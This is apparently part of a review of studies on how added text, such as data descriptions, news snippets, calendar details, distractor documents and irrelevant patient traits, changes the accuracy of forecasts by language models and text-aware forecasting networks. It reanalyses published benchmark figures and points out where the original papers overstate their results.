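One encoder, φ_z, turns the past values into a vector, and another, φ_x, does the same for the text x. The function ψ combines the two vectors, for instance by adding them, and g turns the result into a forecast. An aligned network learns from many past cases how far a given kind of text should move a forecast. A prompted model usually gets no such training and relies on general knowledge.

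### Tasks that need the text

*Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) presents 71 hand-written forecasting tasks in which a good forecast depends on the text. In one, the past values give no sign that the series is about to fall to zero, and GPT-4o forecasts poorly from the numbers alone. The text identifies the numbers as solar power production, so the model can work out that there will be none at night. In another, a cash machine will be inaccessible for a period, according to the text, and the researchers set withdrawals in that period to zero to match. People who reviewed the tasks found the text relevant in 95% of the cases they checked.

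The benchmark's score extends CRPS by giving more weight to the time steps the text is about, such as the days without a working cash machine, and by penalising forecasts that break a limit stated in the text. Lower scores are better. The table shows some results for prompted models that had the text.

| Model | All tasks | Tasks with information about the future | Tasks with causal information |
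| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.159 | 0.075 | 0.398 |
| GPT-4o | 0.274 | 0.121 | 0.858 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.290 | 0.287 | 0.525 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.463 | 0.218 | 0.429 |

GPT-4o and the large Llama model had nearly the same average rank across tasks (4.4 and 4.5), so GPT-4o's higher average error probably comes from a few very bad forecasts. Both did well when the text described a future event and much worse when it described causes. One task's text includes a distractor, the correlation between the target and the number of field fires, along with information making clear that the fires don't affect the target.

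Because the researchers picked or altered the Context is Key data so that the text would matter, the benchmark measures whether models can use text but not how often ordinary text helps. In *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether its rankings carry over to real text. Their benchmark, TimesX, pairs 190 real series, including search trends, commodity prices and exchange rates, with text that agents collected from the web and checked. On the Context is Key tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash with the text was far ahead of TimesFM-2.5, a network pretrained on numerical series that takes no text input. On TimesX the two were almost level, with scaled errors of 0.650 for Gemini and 0.645 for TimesFM, where 1 is the error of a forecast that repeats the last season's values.

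### Text attached to ordinary data

Zhang and colleagues compared aligned networks and prompted language models with methods that use only the numbers, on 14 existing data sets from fields such as health, energy and farming. The numbers-only methods had the lowest squared error on 6 data sets, aligned networks on 6 and prompted language models on 2.

The fairest test of the text's effect is to compare the same forecasting network with and without it. Chronos is pretrained on a large collection of numerical series. The table gives its mean squared error alone and when aligned with text, next to the error of the best prompted language model for each row.

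| Data | Chronos, numbers only | Chronos with text | Best prompted language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agriculture | 0.161 | 0.167 | 0.113 |
| Medical | 0.596 | 0.497 | 0.642 |
| Health | 1.169 | 1.370 | 2.536 |
| Weather | 0.184 | 0.248 | 0.227 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.466 | 0.471 | 0.749 |

Text lowered Chronos's error on 8 data sets and raised it on 6, and the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.42). The prompted models did much worse on average, but that is weak evidence about the effect of text, because they also lack the numerical skill of a dedicated forecaster. Prompted models with higher scores on a general reasoning test made smaller errors, though none was as accurate as Chronos.

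According to Zhang and colleagues, text helps most when the text model is strong, the numerical model is fairly weak, the method of combining them suits the task, training data is plentiful, and the text complements the past values. The weak-model and complementary-text conditions are closely related, since a weak numerical model leaves more in the series for text to explain.

Existing data sets can also make text seem more useful for forecasting than it is. *Fidel-TS* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of leakage. Text collected after the fact may include documents published after the forecast date, or may state the outcome outright. The paper's benchmark avoids both by using only text with a known schedule, such as weather forecasts and planned changes to a building's controls. On this benchmark, gains from text depended on the network's design and on how relevant the text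 was. Language models prompted directly generally did worse than dedicated forecasters over long horizons, and their forecasts were often imprecise or in the wrong format.

A language model may also have memorized the outcome from its training data. Liu and colleagues compared forecasts for 120 search-trend series before and after June 2024, the training cutoff of two language models. Gemini 2.0 Flash's scaled error rose from 0.514 to 0.594 and DeepSeek-V3's from 0.606 to 0.681. The errors of two numerical networks, whose training data excluded both periods, rose by less than 2%. Tests on old data can therefore overstate how well a language model with text would forecast new data.

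### Plain descriptions and reasoning instructions

Instructions on how to reason are also part of a prompt's context. *Context information can be more important than reasoning for time series forecasting* (Yang, 2025) compared a one-sentence description of the data with six longer prompts, using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. A typical description gives the number of visitors to a place on each of 15 dated days and asks how many will come on the next day, a Sunday. The longer prompts added instructions to the same description. Some only asked the model to think step by step, while others told it to split the series into a trend, a repeating pattern and short-term variation, forecast each and add up the forecasts.

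The table gives MAE. The last row is an average over the six hours that the model had to forecast.

| Data | Plain description | Best of six reasoning prompts | Worst of six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily visitors | 6.63 | 7.17 | 10.17 |
| Daily city temperature | 6.15 | 5.37 | 10.20 |
| Daily electricity use | 412 | 383 | 1,225 |
| Hourly household current | 3.45 | 3.46 | 5.00 |

The plain description was clearly better on one data set, tied on another, and was 7% and 13% worse on the other two. The comparison was with the best of six alternatives, chosen separately for each row after the results were known, so the plain description was at least a safe default. No single reasoning prompt did well everywhere.

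The worst results came from the three-part method when the prompt also included a worked example. Yang read the responses with large errors and found that the model often forecast the repeating pattern without first subtracting the trend. It then added the trend again, so the total came out two or three times too high. The model also made arithmetic mistakes on sums with many terms and often based its forecast on only the last few values.

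The paper's title claims more than the experiment supports. Every prompt contained the description, so the study can't show how much the description itself affected accuracy. It does show that extra instructions the model can't carry out can raise errors in the same way as extra narrative.

### Correct, absent and swapped text

To measure what a description is worth, researchers have to test the model without it, and a swapped-context control then shows whether its content matters. Zheng and colleagues, whose test for useful context appeared in "What it means for background text to act as noise", did both. They started from 65 collections of real series and built their data set, CAF-7M, in four steps:

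1. They cut each series into windows, each with a stretch of past values and the future values that followed.
2. A Llama model saw both parts and wrote a plausible scenario to explain how the future differed from the past. Its instructions were to describe effects in relative terms, such as "20% lower", and to avoid exact values.
3. A quick check removed scenarios that didn't name the quantity or didn't fit it.
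4. For the test windows, GPT-5.2 forecast the future 25 times with the scenario and 25 times without it. The researchers accepted the window if the scenario lowered the error and rejected it otherwise.

They measured the error with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), estimated from the 25 answers as the average distance between an answer and the true value, minus half the average distance between two answers.

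The accepted set has 904 windows. The researchers tested a range of language models on each window with its own scenario, with no scenario, and with a scenario from another window. On the accepted windows, the matching scenario substantially improved every model's forecasts, while a scenario from another window was no better than none. The gain therefore came from the scenario's information about that particular series.

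On the rejected windows, forecasts were worse with the text than without it, and larger models lost more accuracy. Larger models also gained more on the accepted windows, so they seem to act on the text more strongly whether it is good or bad.

### The selection problem

GPT-5.2's own results on these two sets prove very little, because the researchers sorted the windows by whether the scenario raised GPT-5.2's error. Suppose the scenarios were worthless and only moved its error up or down by 0.1 at random. The error would rise on about half of the windows, and all of those would go into the rejected set. The text would then appear to add 0.1 to the error on every rejected window, although it did no harm on average.

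Write D for the change in GPT-5.2's error when it gets the text, and split it into a real effect δ and chance variation ε. Mark the same quantities for another model with a prime:

$$D=\delta+\varepsilon,\qquad D'=\delta'+\varepsilon'$$

A window is rejected when D is zero or more, so the average of D over the rejected windows is positive even if δ is always zero. The losses of the other models are informative because their chance variation has nothing to do with the sorting, so each model's average loss on those windows measures only the real effect δ′. These models did lose accuracy on the rejected windows, so some of the rejected text must have been harmful to more than one model.

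It is less clear how widely the harm is shared across models. Zheng and colleagues repeated the sorting on 200 windows with DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models agreed with GPT-5.2 on which windows to accept only 43.5% to 54% of the time, when coin tosses would produce agreement about half the time. Both findings can be true if a minority of scenarios clearly help or clearly harm every model's forecasts and the rest have small effects that vary between models.

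The researchers defend the choice of GPT-5.2 by comparing it with an ideal sorter that always uses the most accurate of the four models' forecasts. GPT-5.2 agreed with that sorter 75% of the time. But it also had the most accurate forecast with text in 46% of the windows, so the ideal sorter was often using GPT-5.2's own forecast.

The text is also unusually good because its writer had seen the values to be forecast. Zheng and colleagues say they were testing whether models can use forward-looking text at all, not estimating the gains in practice.

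### When a trained network gets the wrong text

The same team also trained two aligned networks on seven million windows with unfiltered scenarios. One was their own design, DoubleCast, which adds a text-reading component to Chronos, and the other was an existing design, TimeLLM. The table shows how much each network's error changed on the accepted test windows when the researchers removed or swapped the text. Hard windows are those that Chronos forecast badly from the numbers alone.

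| Network | Text removed, hard | Text removed, easy | Text swapped, hard | Text swapped, easy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoubleCast | +22.0% | +11.1% | +25.2% | +25.4% |
| TimeLLM | −1.5% | −14.0% | +2.0% | −3.6% |

DoubleCast had learned to rely on the text. On easy windows, the wrong text reduced its accuracy more than twice as much as having no text, because the numbers alone would have given a decent forecast. TimeLLM was more accurate without the text, although tests with GPT-5.2 had already shown that the text was useful.

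On real data with real text, DoubleCast's advantage was small. After further training on each data set, its error was about 5% lower than Chronos's on one and 1% to 2% lower on another. Some of this advantage may come from the extra training on the numbers rather than from the text.

### Shuffled calendar text at two model sizes

Michaelsson and Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Textual Context in LLM-Based Time Series Forecasting*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, ran a similar control on bicycle hire in Washington, D.C. Their network reads the last 96 hours of hires and forecasts the next 48. Its core is a language model that stays frozen, meaning that training doesn't change it, and only the layers that feed numbers in and read forecasts out are trained. They built it with a small core (Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters) and a larger one (7 billion),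 and trained each with four kinds of text:

- no text;
- a fixed description of the data, the same for every window;
- the description plus calendar details for that window, such as its dates, days of the week and hours;
- the same calendar details, shuffled so that a Monday morning might get the text for a Saturday evening.

The table gives mean squared error on 3,481 test windows.

| Text | Small core | Larger core |
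| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.3720 | 0.4333 |
| Fixed description | 0.3728 | 0.4162 |
| Correct calendar details | 0.3661 | 0.3562 |
| Shuffled calendar details | 0.3785 | 0.4235 |

With the larger core, correct calendar details cut the error by 18%, and shuffling them removed nearly all of the gain. Both differences were far too large to be due to chance across the test windows. With the small core, no kind of text made a significant difference. The fixed description didn't help at either size, which makes sense because a sentence that is the same for every window gives no information about how the windows differ.

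Shuffled text did not raise the larger core's error above the no-text level, while swapped text raised DoubleCast's error by a quarter. The difference probably comes from when the text was changed. Michaelsson and Nguyen also shuffled the text during training, so the network could learn that it was useless. DoubleCast was trained on matching text and was given the wrong text only in testing. A prompted language model is more like DoubleCast, since it has learned from ordinary writing that what people mention usually matters.

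The larger core was the worst of the eight versions without text, so part of the gain came from the calendar details making up for a weakness of the network. The larger core's best result was not significantly better than that of the small core or of PatchTST (0.3805), a purely numerical network with fewer than half a million parameters.

Text should help most on unusual days. On 450 windows that included one of seven holidays or memorial days, the larger core with calendar details had 18% less error than PatchTST, compared with 4% less on ordinary days. Its error was 45% lower than PatchTST's around Christmas Eve but 21% higher around Columbus Day. The largest gain, 59%, was on 11 September. I doubt the calendar explains it, because that is a normal working day for most people. Each date appears in 71 overlapping windows, so each date's percentage describes a single stretch of a few days.

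### Better text for the same series

Researchers can also keep the series the same and improve the text. Liu and colleagues took nine data sets from an older benchmark, Time-MMD, whose text came from keyword searches of the web. They replaced its event descriptions with new ones from their own agents, which looked for events that could explain movements in the series, checked facts and dates, and filled in missing details. The numbers, prompt wording and model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) stayed the same. The scaled error fell 7.3%, from 0.906 to 0.840. This comparison doesn't show whether the old text was better or worse than none, but a study that used only the old text would have underestimated how useful text can be.

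On their own benchmark they then varied the kinds of text that Gemini received.

| Text in the prompt | Scaled error |
| --- | --- |
| Description of the series | 0.787 |
| Description and dates | 0.670 |
| Description, dates and related series | 0.674 |
| Description, dates and events | 0.674 |
| All four | 0.650 |

Dates, including upcoming holidays, account for most of the improvement. Adding only related series or only events did nothing, but adding both helped a little. Liu and colleagues suggest that a related series may show the model how strongly an event acts. When forecasting petrol prices, for instance, the model could use how far the oil price moved after a production cut. This explanation is a guess, and the gain is only 3%, but if it is right, testing details one at a time can miss useful ones.

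The benefit also depended on the subject. For shopping-related searches, Gemini with text ranked first of 13 methods and TimesFM seventh, probably because sales follow the calendar. These searches reflect the behaviour of a whole population, and a single household's milk purchases may follow the calendar much less closely.

### Text that the forecaster has to find

In all of these tests, someone had already chosen the text. *Dr-CiK* (Tang, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds a search step. It takes 279 forecasting tasks, many of them from Context is Key, splits the useful text for each across several documents, and mixes these with 25 distractor documents per task. A research agent has to search the whole collection, decide what is relevant and write a summary for the forecaster.

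The distractors come in five kinds. The invented examples below are for the task of forecasting bicycle hires in a city that expects a rail strike next week.

| Kind | What is wrong with it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevant | It has no bearing on the forecast | The scheme's bicycles have new bells |
| Wrong variable | It affects something else about the same scheme | A supplier's delay will raise repair costs next week |
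| Wrong entity | It applies to a different place | A road closure will halve hires in a neighbouring city |
| Wrong period | It falls outside the forecast window | A rail strike doubled hires last March |
| False history | It contradicts the past values | Hires have fallen all year and will keep falling |

A careful reader can rule out all of these by checking the task details or the past values. The researchers wrote most of them to push the forecast in the wrong direction, so they are misleading rather than irrelevant.

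The next table gives scaled CRPS for two forecasters that received summaries from different agents. The forecasters are a small Gemini 3.1 model, prompted directly, and Aurora, a trained network that takes numbers and text.

| Text given to the forecaster | Useful evidence found | Distractors avoided | Error, Gemini | Error, Aurora |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 0.341 | 0.484 |
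| Original text | – | – | 0.253 | 0.487 |
| Summary by Codex | 27.9% | 42.3% | 0.336 | 0.484 |
| Summary by OpenDR | 4.3% | 23.9% | 0.566 | 0.483 |
| Summary by DrBench | 3.4% | 28.8% | 0.599 | 0.484 |
| Summary by simple retrieval | 3.9% | 21.0% | 0.610 | 0.481 |
| Summary by Bench2Future | 3.3% | 22.7% | 0.649 | 0.483 |

The original text cut Gemini's error by 26%, and the worst summary raised it by 90%. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found far more of the evidence than the others, but forecasts made with its summaries were no more accurate than forecasts made without text. Aurora's error stayed almost the same with every text because it ignored the useful text as well as the distractors. A forecaster whose error doesn't rise with distractors therefore can't necessarily distinguish bad text from useful text.

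Agents fell mostly for the documents with a false history, although all five kinds were about equally common. Spotting a false history requires comparing a claim in the text with a column of numbers, which the agents seem to have done rarely.

In a smaller test with Gemini, Tang and colleagues removed the distractors from Codex's summaries, which closed about half of the gap between having no text and having the right text. When they gave Gemini the full documents containing the useful evidence, without distractors, its forecasts were much worse than with no text. The same facts in a short summary roughly halved its error. The relevant information hurt the forecasts because it came in long documents that Gemini had to piece together while also forecasting.

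Ram, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *TSFM Meets LLM*, look at changes to the text from the other side. In their system, a language model reads the text and makes a rough forecast several times, and a numerical network uses that forecast as one of its inputs. The network also gets a measure of how far to trust it:

$$c_{t+j}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(m^{(1)}_{t+j},\dots,m^{(N)}_{t+j}\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{past values})}$$

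The m values are the language model's N forecasts for the step j steps ahead. If they agree closely, c is small and the network learns to rely on them. Altering real text in ways that largely kept its meaning for the forecast hardly changed the error, so the system does not depend much on exact wording.

Text that changes the meaning is a harder test for this design. The measure c is small when the language model's forecasts agree with each other, and the network relies on them most when c is small. A confident false claim, such as a warning of a strike that will not happen, could push all the forecasts in the same wrong direction, and the network would then rely heavily on them even though they were wrong.

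## Event forecasts and risk scores with added news or personal detail

People now ask language models many yes-or-no questions about future events, such as whether a tariff will rise by June, and the model answers with a probability. They also ask for scores, such as a patient's risk of hospital admission. The right answer to either kind of question can't be calculated, so the effect of added text is harder to judge than in a word problem.

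Probability theory does say how far a text should move a forecast. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{text})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{text})}=\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}\times\frac{P(\text{text}\mid\text{yes})}{P(\text{text}\mid\text{no})}$$

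Suppose a rail strike has a 20% chance of going ahead, which is odds of 0.25. A newspaper then reports that talks have collapsed. If such reports appear three times as often before strikes that go ahead as before strikes that don't, the odds rise to 0.75 and the probability to 43%.

Irrelevant text has a likelihood ratio of 1, so any change it causes in a forecast is an error. But news is usually somewhat relevant and should change the forecast, so the error is changing it too much, too little or in the wrong direction.

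### Ten news snippets per question

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, collected about 10,000 questions from three prediction sites, where people trade or vote on future events. They removed trivial ones, such as a daily coin flip, and tested four models on 150 of the 392 that remained. The questions date from January to July 2025, after the models' training data ended. Each model answered first from the question alone, then with up to ten news snippets from a search service. The researchers allowed only news from before the question was created and deleted later articles that slipped through.

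The table gives accuracy in percent, without news and then with it.

| Subject | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entertainment | 68 → 56 | 68 → 40 | 64 → 44 | 52 → 56 |
| Technology | 68 → 52 | 64 → 48 | 72 → 64 | 68 → 68 |
| Geopolitics | 84 → 80 | 84 → 80 | 88 → 76 | 84 → 84 |
| Politics | 68 → 64 | 64 → 68 | 72 → 68 | 64 → 72 |
| Sports | 48 → 60 | 48 → 64 | 60 → 56 | 52 → 56 |
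| Finance | 44 → 56 | 48 → 52 | 40 → 68 | 56 → 60 |
| Average | 63.3 → 61.3 | 62.7 → 58.7 | 66.0 → 62.7 | 62.7 → 66.0 |

News lowered the average accuracy of three models and raised that of GPT-5, but each change was only three to six questions out of 150. Each subject has 25 questions, so one question is worth 4 points of a subject's accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest loss, six questions. Its changes by subject show that at least 18 of its answers switched between right and wrong. If 18 answers switch at random, the net change has a standard deviation of 4.2, so a loss of six could easily be chance.

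The differences between subjects are larger. Averaged over the four models, adding news lowered scores by 14 points in entertainment and 10 in technology, and raised them by 12 in finance and 7 in sports. Finance questions often depend on a current price, which news can supply. But all four models answered the same 25 questions per subject, so a few misleading snippets could lower several scores at once.

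Karkar and Chopra also report Brier scores, but at least one of them is impossible if each probability agreed with the model's answer. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right without news. Each right answer would then score at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could not exceed 0.34, but the published figure is 0.40. The scoring probably sometimes treated a model's confidence in "no" as its probability of "yes". The paper's appendix records one "no" answer as 0.66 and another, where the model wrote 0.65, as 0.35. The accuracy figures are safer to use because they don't depend on the confidence.

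### Three ways news can mislead

Karkar and Chopra read the models' reasoning and describe three failures. Recency bias means giving the latest news too much weight against longer-run patterns. Rumour overweighting means treating speculation as settled. Definition drift means that the added text changes what the model takes the question to be about. The paper illustrates each with one case. The table gives the probabilities from the full transcripts in the paper's appendix and the likelihood ratio that each change in probability implies.

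| Question | "Yes" without news | "Yes" with news | Implied likelihood ratio | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 above 6,050 on 13 June? | 34% | 54% | 2.3 | No |
| Tariffs on China above 150% by the end of June? | 12% | 42% | 5.3 | No |
| Will MATS applications open in March? | 58% | 35% | 0.39 | Yes |

The S&P 500 case is the example of recency bias. The question was whether the index would close above 6,050, and it dates from 11 June 2025, two trading days before the deadline. Without news, the model had no current index level, so it considered several. It estimated the chance of closing above 6,050 at about 10% from 5,800, 25–40% from just under 6,000, and 50–65% from 6,000 or more. The average was 34%, and it answered "no". The news snippets reported that the index had just returned to 6,000 and that strategists were raising their targets. With these added, the model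 rated a 0.8% rise in two sessions about as likely as not, gave a probability of 54% and answered "yes". The index did not close above 6,050.

Karkar and Chopra call this an overconfident bet, but 54% is close to even odds, and one outcome can't show that it was wrong. The news also gave the model the index's level, which its first answer lacked. Before reading any news, the model had put the chance at 50–65% if the index stood at 6,000 or more, so its new forecast was largely consistent with its earlier reasoning. The weak point is that 50–65% estimate. If the index typically moves about 1% a day, up or down at random, the probability of a rise of more than 0.8% over two days is a little under 30%. The excited tone of the coverage may have kept the model from doing that calculation, but the model had already made the same mistake without it.

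The tariff case is meant to show a model giving too much weight to rumours. In the paper's main text, the model switches from "no" to "yes" after reading headlines that described a rise to 150% as likely. In the appendix, it still answers "no" with the news, but with less confidence. Raising the probability somewhat was reasonable, since the snippets reported that tariffs had already reached 125% or 145%, and a step from 145% to above 150% is much smaller than the one the model first assumed. Whether 42% was too high depends on how often such headlines come before an actual rise, which a single case can't show.

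Definition drift is the clearest error. Without news, the model took MATS to be an academic programme whose summer round usually opens in March. The search service returned snippets about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. The model then reasoned that a trade show held in late March must open registration months earlier, and lowered its forecast. The snippets were irrelevant to the question, so the right likelihood ratio was 1. They resemble Tang and colleagues' wrong-entity distractors, except that nobody planted them.

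In the other two cases, the news was relevant, and the only doubt is how much weight it deserved. Deleting the trucking snippets would have done no harm, but deleting the report that the index had reached 6,000 would have removed the most useful fact available. Karkar and Chopra don't report how often each failure occurred, so it is unclear which accounts for most of the lost accuracy.

### When news raises every forecast

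Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, ran a larger test of two small open models, using 500 resolved questions from prediction sites and a collection of 17.4 million news articles. To keep out later information, they retrieved only articles that a web crawler had saved in the 60 days before each forecast date. The table shows how news changed the forecasts when the models read it without special instructions.

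| Measure | Qwen2.5 7B, no news | Qwen2.5 7B, news | Hermes 3 8B, no news | Hermes 3 8B, news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.159 | 0.250 | 0.192 | 0.226 |
| Average forecast of "yes" | 33% | 49% | 42% | 48% |
| Ranking score (higher is better) | 0.707 | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.750 |

The ranking score is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that did not. News improved it slightly for both models but made their Brier scores worse. The Brier score splits into two parts, which shows how both can be true. Write p for the forecast and y for the outcome, with bars for averages over all questions:

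$$\text{Brier}=(\bar p-\bar y)^2+\operatorname{Var}(p-y)$$

Only 15% of the events happened. Qwen's forecasts were on average 18 points too high without news, which adds 0.032 to its Brier score, and 34 points too high with news, which adds 0.116. This increase in overestimation accounts for about nine tenths of the rise in Qwen's Brier score, and the same effect accounts for all of the rise in Hermes's. The news therefore held some useful information about which events were likelier, but it also raised forecasts overall. One likely reason is that journalists write about a merger or a ceasefire when it looks possible and seldom report that nothing has changed.

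Neither model forecast well. Answering 15% to every question would have scored 0.127, better than either model with or without news, and the prediction sites' prices scored 0.074. Lu and Zhang also ran the same Qwen model twice on identical inputs with different random seeds. The forecasts differed by 6 points on average, and 12% of the answers switched between "yes" and "no". Differences of a few questions between single runs, like those in Karkar and Chopra's averages, may therefore be due to chance, although they used a setting that removes most of this randomness.

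Stronger models improved when given better-checked news. In *LEAF*, Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recent models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok. A search agent gathered events published before each forecast date, and two other agents had to agree on whether each event was real and when it became public. Adding these events improved the proprietary models' probability forecasts by 25%.

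The checking also reduced the kind of leakage that *Fidel-TS* describes in time-series data. Tan and colleagues asked 47 specialists to examine 500 cases. Without the two checking agents, 8.6% of the cases contained information from after the forecast date, and with them 1.6% did. The specialists agreed with only 17.3% of the search agent's explanations of why an event would affect the thing to be forecast, and the researchers left these explanations out of the models' prompts. A model that links a world event to a particular share price on such weak grounds would probably also overreact to news.

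Another check by Tan and colleagues suggests that models respond partly to tone. They built sets of events in which between 0% and 100% had a tone that matched what later happened, such as gloomy news before a fall. Forecast error fell as the matching share rose (a correlation of −0.97). When the researchers took the matching events from a different target, in effect a swapped-context control, the correlation weakened to −0.54. Some of the gain may therefore have come from tone alone, though the weaker correlation is not firm evidence because there were only six levels of matching.

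Some models instead react too little to news. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) used 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item to compare the change in a model's forecast after one news item with the change in the average forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site. Small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, mostly changed their forecasts too little. Their changes matched the crowd's direction (up, down or unchanged) 22% to 35% of the time, while random guessing among the three directions would match about a third of the time.

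Models specially trained in reasoning did best in this test. When the researchers asked these models directly which way the news should move the forecast, the 8-billion-parameter one matched the crowd almost half the time, so it could interpret the news better than it could turn it into a probability. Giving models every news item since the question opened, instead of just the latest, reduced the two larger models' agreement with the crowd, because they more often moved their forecasts when the crowd had not. One weakness of the measure is that models gave their confidence on a scale of 1 to 10, which could not express a change of two or three percentage points.

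### A market price as a starting point

Richer text helped consistently in a study of earnings calls, where companies publicly discuss their results. On the trading site Kalshi, people bet on whether a company will use a given word in its next call, and a contract's price can be read as a probability. In *Forecasting Future Language*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 856 of these markets from April to December 2025, using only information from at least seven days before each call.

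| Forecast | Brier score | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model, question only | 0.264 | 63.1 |
| Model with news | 0.237 | 66.2 |
| Model with the previous call's transcript | 0.204 | 70.0 |
| Model with news and transcript | 0.199 | 70.1 |
| Model with news, transcript and market price as plain text | 0.167 | 74.4 |
| Model with news, transcript and market price as a starting point | 0.147 | 78.2 |
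| Market price alone, no model | 0.140 | 79.8 |
| 70% market price, 30% model with starting point | 0.139 | 80.3 |

The transcript of the previous quarter's call helped most because executives repeat themselves, which makes it direct evidence of the words they will use in the next one. It is closer to the past values of a time series than to background narrative. News helped when the model had nothing else, but once the model had the transcript, adding up to 100 news items produced only about one more right answer in 856.

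Adding the same text to the market price made the model's forecasts less accurate than the price alone. When the prompt presented the price, the best single forecast available, as one more fact alongside the transcript and the news, the model was right 74.4% of the time. Copying the price would have been right 79.8% of the time, or on about 46 more questions. Kim and colleagues then told the model to decide whether the price was too high, too low or fair, to adjust it when the evidence was clear, and to lean towards it when uncertain. These instructions recovered most of the loss, though the model still did slightly worse than the price alone.

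The model and the price fell on opposite sides of 50% in only 70 markets. The price had the lower Brier score in 42 of them and the model in 28. The model did best where the price was between 50% and 70%, with the lower score in 22 of 38 markets, though that could easily be chance. Outside that range, it had the lower score in 6 of 32.

The last row of the table gives the market price a weight of 0.7 and the model's forecast a weight of 0.3, so a price of 45% and a forecast of 80% combine to 0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 80 = 55.5%. This mixture beat the price by 0.001 on the Brier score and got about four more answers right. The 856 markets come from 70 earnings calls, so many of their outcomes are related, and a gain that small is not good evidence that the model's forecast added information missing from the price. There is much stronger evidence that giving the model a starting point improves its own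 forecast. This may not apply to small models, because Yuan and colleagues gave theirs the crowd's forecast and found no improvement.

### Irrelevant traits in a psychiatric risk score

Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, tested personal details that, unlike news, should have no bearing on the prediction. They invented 50 patients, each with 15 features such as age, diagnosis and depression score, and asked four models for a numerical risk of hospitalization. They then added traits such as eye colour, favourite season, pet preference and whether the patient liked chocolate, in random batches of five, up to 50 traits. They used four styles of prompt and ran every combination five times, for a total of 44,000 runs.

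Their measure of instability is the absolute change from the score for the patient's basic profile:

$$\Delta_m(p,c_t,k)=\big|\,\bar r_m(p,c_t,k)-\bar r_m(p,c_0,k)\,\big|$$

Here m is the model, p the prompt style and k the patient. c₀ is the basic profile, c_t is the same profile with 5t added traits, and r̄ is the average score over the five runs. If a patient averages 40 on the basic profile and either 46 or 34 with ten added traits, the deviation is 6.

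The researchers tested whether the deviation kept growing as they added traits. A small p-value in the table means the growth is hard to explain by chance.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Clinical judgement | Human impact | Logical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | <0.001 | 0.002 | 0.183 | 0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | <0.001 | 0.012 | 0.603 | 0.999 |
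| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.057 | 0.954 | 0.005 | 0.673 |

Because they ran many tests, Panda and colleagues set a stricter significance threshold of 0.05/11, or about 0.0045. At that threshold, the deviation grew significantly in all four conditions for GPT-4o mini, three for Llama, one for Claude and none for Gemini. Gemini came closest to the threshold with the human-impact prompt, which stresses the patient's vulnerability. The paper's conclusion that irrelevant features shifted the outputs in nearly all settings is too strong, since only half of the 16 tests support it.

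The test checks only whether the deviation grows, so a model could also change its score at the first added trait and then hold steady. Panda and colleagues report a similar pattern, with every model shifting most when the first five traits were added. Random variation between runs would produce the same pattern, because the deviation is zero by definition for the basic profile and chance alone makes it positive after that. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang subtracted a noise floor in their invented-word test, but Panda and colleagues did not. The rising deviations for GPT-4o mini and Llama are better evidence, because constant noise would not make the deviation grow.

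The models also listed how much each feature had contributed to the score. Some gave "likes vegetables" −0.2 and speaking two languages −0.5, the latter as possible protection against cognitive decline. One gave having a driving licence +0.5 as a "potential barrier to accessing care". The size and direction of these weights varied from patient to patient. Two of the prompt styles required the contributions to add up exactly, which may have made the models more likely to assign a meaning to every feature. The researchers note that these explanations may not describe what produced the score.

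A few of the traits, such as relationship status and whether the patient exercises, may be relevant, since a psychiatrist might reasonably ask about them. Because the patients are invented, nobody knows which of them would have gone into hospital, so the study can show that scores changed but not that they became less accurate. The absolute value also doesn't show whether the added traits made patients look sicker or healthier.

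### Invented biographies and elections

An election has a true result, and it lets researchers check personal detail against reality. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, studied simulated voters, which some companies and researchers use as a cheap substitute for surveys. They drew 1,000 people per state from US census figures and had language models describe them in four increasingly rich ways:

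- Census facts only: age, sex, race and state, with no text from a model.
- The same facts plus measurable details that a model chose, such as income, education and occupation.
- All of those plus subjective details, such as political affiliation and leisure preferences.
- A free-form biography that a model wrote from the census facts.

A model then read each description and voted as that person. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the descriptions and voted, the census facts gave the result closest to the real 2024 election. Each richer kind of description moved the simulated vote further towards the Democrats, and the richest produced a Democratic win in every state. Simulated votes for 2016 and 2020 drifted the same way, even though the real results were probably in the training data. Li and colleagues found similar errors when one model wrote the descriptions and another voted.

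A real customer's purchase history can hold new information, but a model that invents a hobby for a 45-year-old in Ohio has only the census facts to work from. The biography can only reflect what the model already associates with those facts, along with the model's own slant. If the biography includes a party, that nearly determines the predicted vote. Part of the error therefore arises when a model writes the biography, before any model forecasts from it.

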